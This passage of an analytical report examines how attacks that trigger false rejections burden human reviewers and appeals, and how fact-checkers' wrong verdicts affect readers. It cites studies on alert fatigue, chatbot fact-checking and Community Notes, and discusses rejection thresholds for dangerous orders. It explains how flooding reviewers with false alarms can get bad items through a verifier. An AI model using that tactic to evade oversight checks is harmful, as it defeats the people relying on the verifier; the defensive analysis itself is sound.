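| Block all, reverse half the false rejections on appeal | 99 | 495 | 5 | 5 |
| Review 300, block the rest | 0 | 716 | 5 | 5 |
| Review 300, let the rest pass | 0 | 0 | 5 | 74 |

Human review works until the attack produces more flagged items than the reviewers can handle. Most flagged items then get the default treatment. Blocking them by default causes 716 false rejections, while letting them pass causes 69 additional false acceptances, even though the attacker hasn't disguised a single bad item. An operator with A at 99R should prefer blocking, which costs about 1,200R, to letting the items pass, which costs about 7,300R.

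Real reviewers also make mistakes, especially when most alarms are false. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites studies in which clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug-safety alerts, and others in which 86 to 99 percent of alerts from clinical monitoring systems were false. These figures show that overriding alerts can become routine, but many of the overrides were probably correct, so we can't tell from them how many valid alerts the clinicians dismissed.

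*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways human scrutiny declines. Reviewers may come to trust an automated system too much and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests for approval can also tire them until they respond by reflex.

A reviewer who trusts the verifier too much will uphold its false rejections, while one who has learned that most alarms are false may override them all. During the attack in the example, the second reviewer would be right 91 percent of the time but would let through all 95 bad items the verifier had caught. An attacker could therefore use false rejections to get a bad item accepted later, just as false alarms can lead an administrator to switch off an intrusion detector.

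Delaying the decision is a compromise between blocking and passing. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal from an intrusion detector is costly, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, in which the operator waits before responding to a signal. If the operator used that time to look for further signs of trouble, an attacker would need to do more than trigger a single alarm. Waiting suits a suspicious account better than a payment or a breaking news story, where a delay can do as much harm as a rejection.

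Appeals have the same bottleneck as review, since the attack gives five times as many people grounds to appeal. Their one advantage is that the person appealing may have evidence the verifier lacked, such as proof that a planted document is fake.

### Readers who see a wrong verdict

False rejections also affect people who read the verdicts. For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, while others saw fact-checks by people or none.

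ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it labeled 3 true and 4 false, and was unsure about 13. If the unsure verdicts count as abstentions, its false rejection rate was 20 percent.

When ChatGPT called a true headline false, participants who saw its verdict were 12.75 percentage points less likely to believe the headline than participants who saw no fact-checks. Overall, ChatGPT's verdicts did not improve how well people told true headlines from false ones. Human fact-checks did, mainly by increasing belief in the true headlines by about 16 points.

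The result for wrongly rejected headlines comes from only four headlines and an old model, and the breakdown by verdict was not in the study's original plan. A newer experiment found the same effect with a much more accurate fact-checker. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans discussed headlines with chatbots based on GPT-5.1. The chatbots searched either left-leaning or right-leaning news sources and correctly labelled 80 to 91 percent of true headlines.

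Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after the conversation. The two columns show average changes in two versions of the experiment.

| Chatbot's verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True headline called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

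A false rejection changed trust more than twice as much as a false acceptance. However, the wrong verdicts were the chatbot's own mistakes and were not randomly assigned, so the headlines it wrongly rejected may differ in other ways from those it wrongly accepted. The comparison still gives an operator reason to doubt that a fact-checker's false rejections are nearly harmless. Such a rejection would be especially useful to a politician seeking the liar's dividend.

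### Few verdicts of "true"

A reader who sees a true claim wrongly labelled false is unlikely to find another fact-checker confirming it, because fact-checkers rarely publish "true" verdicts. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) analysed about 116,000 verdicts from 39 professional fact-checking organisations and found that only 8 percent were "true". Among organisations with at least 500 verdicts, the median share was 1.1 percent. Across all the organisations, the share fell from 13 percent in 2015–2018 to 5 percent in 2022–2024.

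Fact-checkers choose which claims to check and tend to choose dubious ones, so the low share of "true" verdicts doesn't mean that they judge true claims unfairly. One organisation in the data, Wisconsin Watch, answers readers' questions, and 74 percent of its verdicts were "true".

Wack and Warren studied which claims ordinary people doubt by collecting posts on the social network X that users had asked its AI assistant, Grok, to check. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok labeled true or false, it labeled 51.4 percent true. Grok's verdicts can be wrong, but a second AI system that checked a sample agreed with 84 percent of the "true" verdicts among the claims it could resolve. People who doubt a post enough to ask about it therefore seem to be wrong about half the time.

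X's correction system, Community Notes, can't display a defence of a true post, because X's rules allow it to display only notes that call a post misleading. Volunteers write the notes and rate each other's. In the sample, they wrote 2,981 notes defending posts, and X displayed none of them, although raters marked these notes helpful more often than notes criticising posts.

Only 1.6 percent of the posts that Grok judged true had a displayed note calling them misleading, and more than a third of those notes addressed matters such as missing context without disputing the main claim. Nearly 90 percent of the posts had no note of any kind. The system's main weakness is that if an attacker got a misleading note displayed on a true post, volunteers could not counter it by displaying a note confirming the post.

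The shortage of "true" verdicts could also bias automated fact-checkers trained on this data. If 92 percent of the training claims are rated something other than true, the fact-checker starts with odds of 11.5 to 1 against any claim. Suppose it then gives a claim an 80 percent chance of being false, or odds of 4 to 1. If the claim comes from posts like those people asked Grok about, roughly half of which are true, Elkan's correction lowers the odds to 4 / 11.5, or a 26 percent chance of being false. An operator who used the uncorrected score would reject a claim that is probably true.

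### When one false acceptance could be catastrophic

Some false acceptances are so harmful that an operator should tolerate many false rejections to prevent them. Suppose a verifier screens orders for materials that someone could use to make a weapon, and a false acceptance does 10,000 times as much harm as a false rejection. The attack in the earlier example caused 792 additional false rejections, which together would do less than a tenth as much harm as one false acceptance. Relaxing the threshold to prevent those rejections would do more harm than good if it let through even one more dangerous order.

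If accepting a false claim does more harm than rejecting a true one, the operator has a strong reason to keep a low threshold for rejection during an attack, even if most of the rejections are known to be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used similar reasoning to design a debate method that rejects true claims when the arguments for them are fragile. But this reasoning sets no limit on how low the threshold should go. Hartnett and colleagues note that as the harm from missing a sensitive item grows without limit, a cautious classifier ends up labelling everything sensitive. Similarly, a verifier that rejects everything never accepts a false claim, but it provides no information.

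Operators can limit the damage by applying the strict threshold only where a catastrophe is possible. If 100 of the 9,900 good items were orders for dangerous materials, a 10 percent false rejection rate on those orders would affect about 10 customers instead of 990. The other items could have a more lenient threshold. An attacker would then try to make ordinary items look dangerous enough for the strict threshold, so the operator should sort items by something hard to fake, such as the product ordered, rather than the wording of the request.

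The argument also assumes that rejecting an item is the safe choice. For a verifier that screens accident reports, rejecting a true report that a power plant's cooling system has failed may be the catastrophic mistake. If a false rejection does 99 times as much harm as a false acceptance, the operator should act on a report unless the probability that it is false is above 99 percent.
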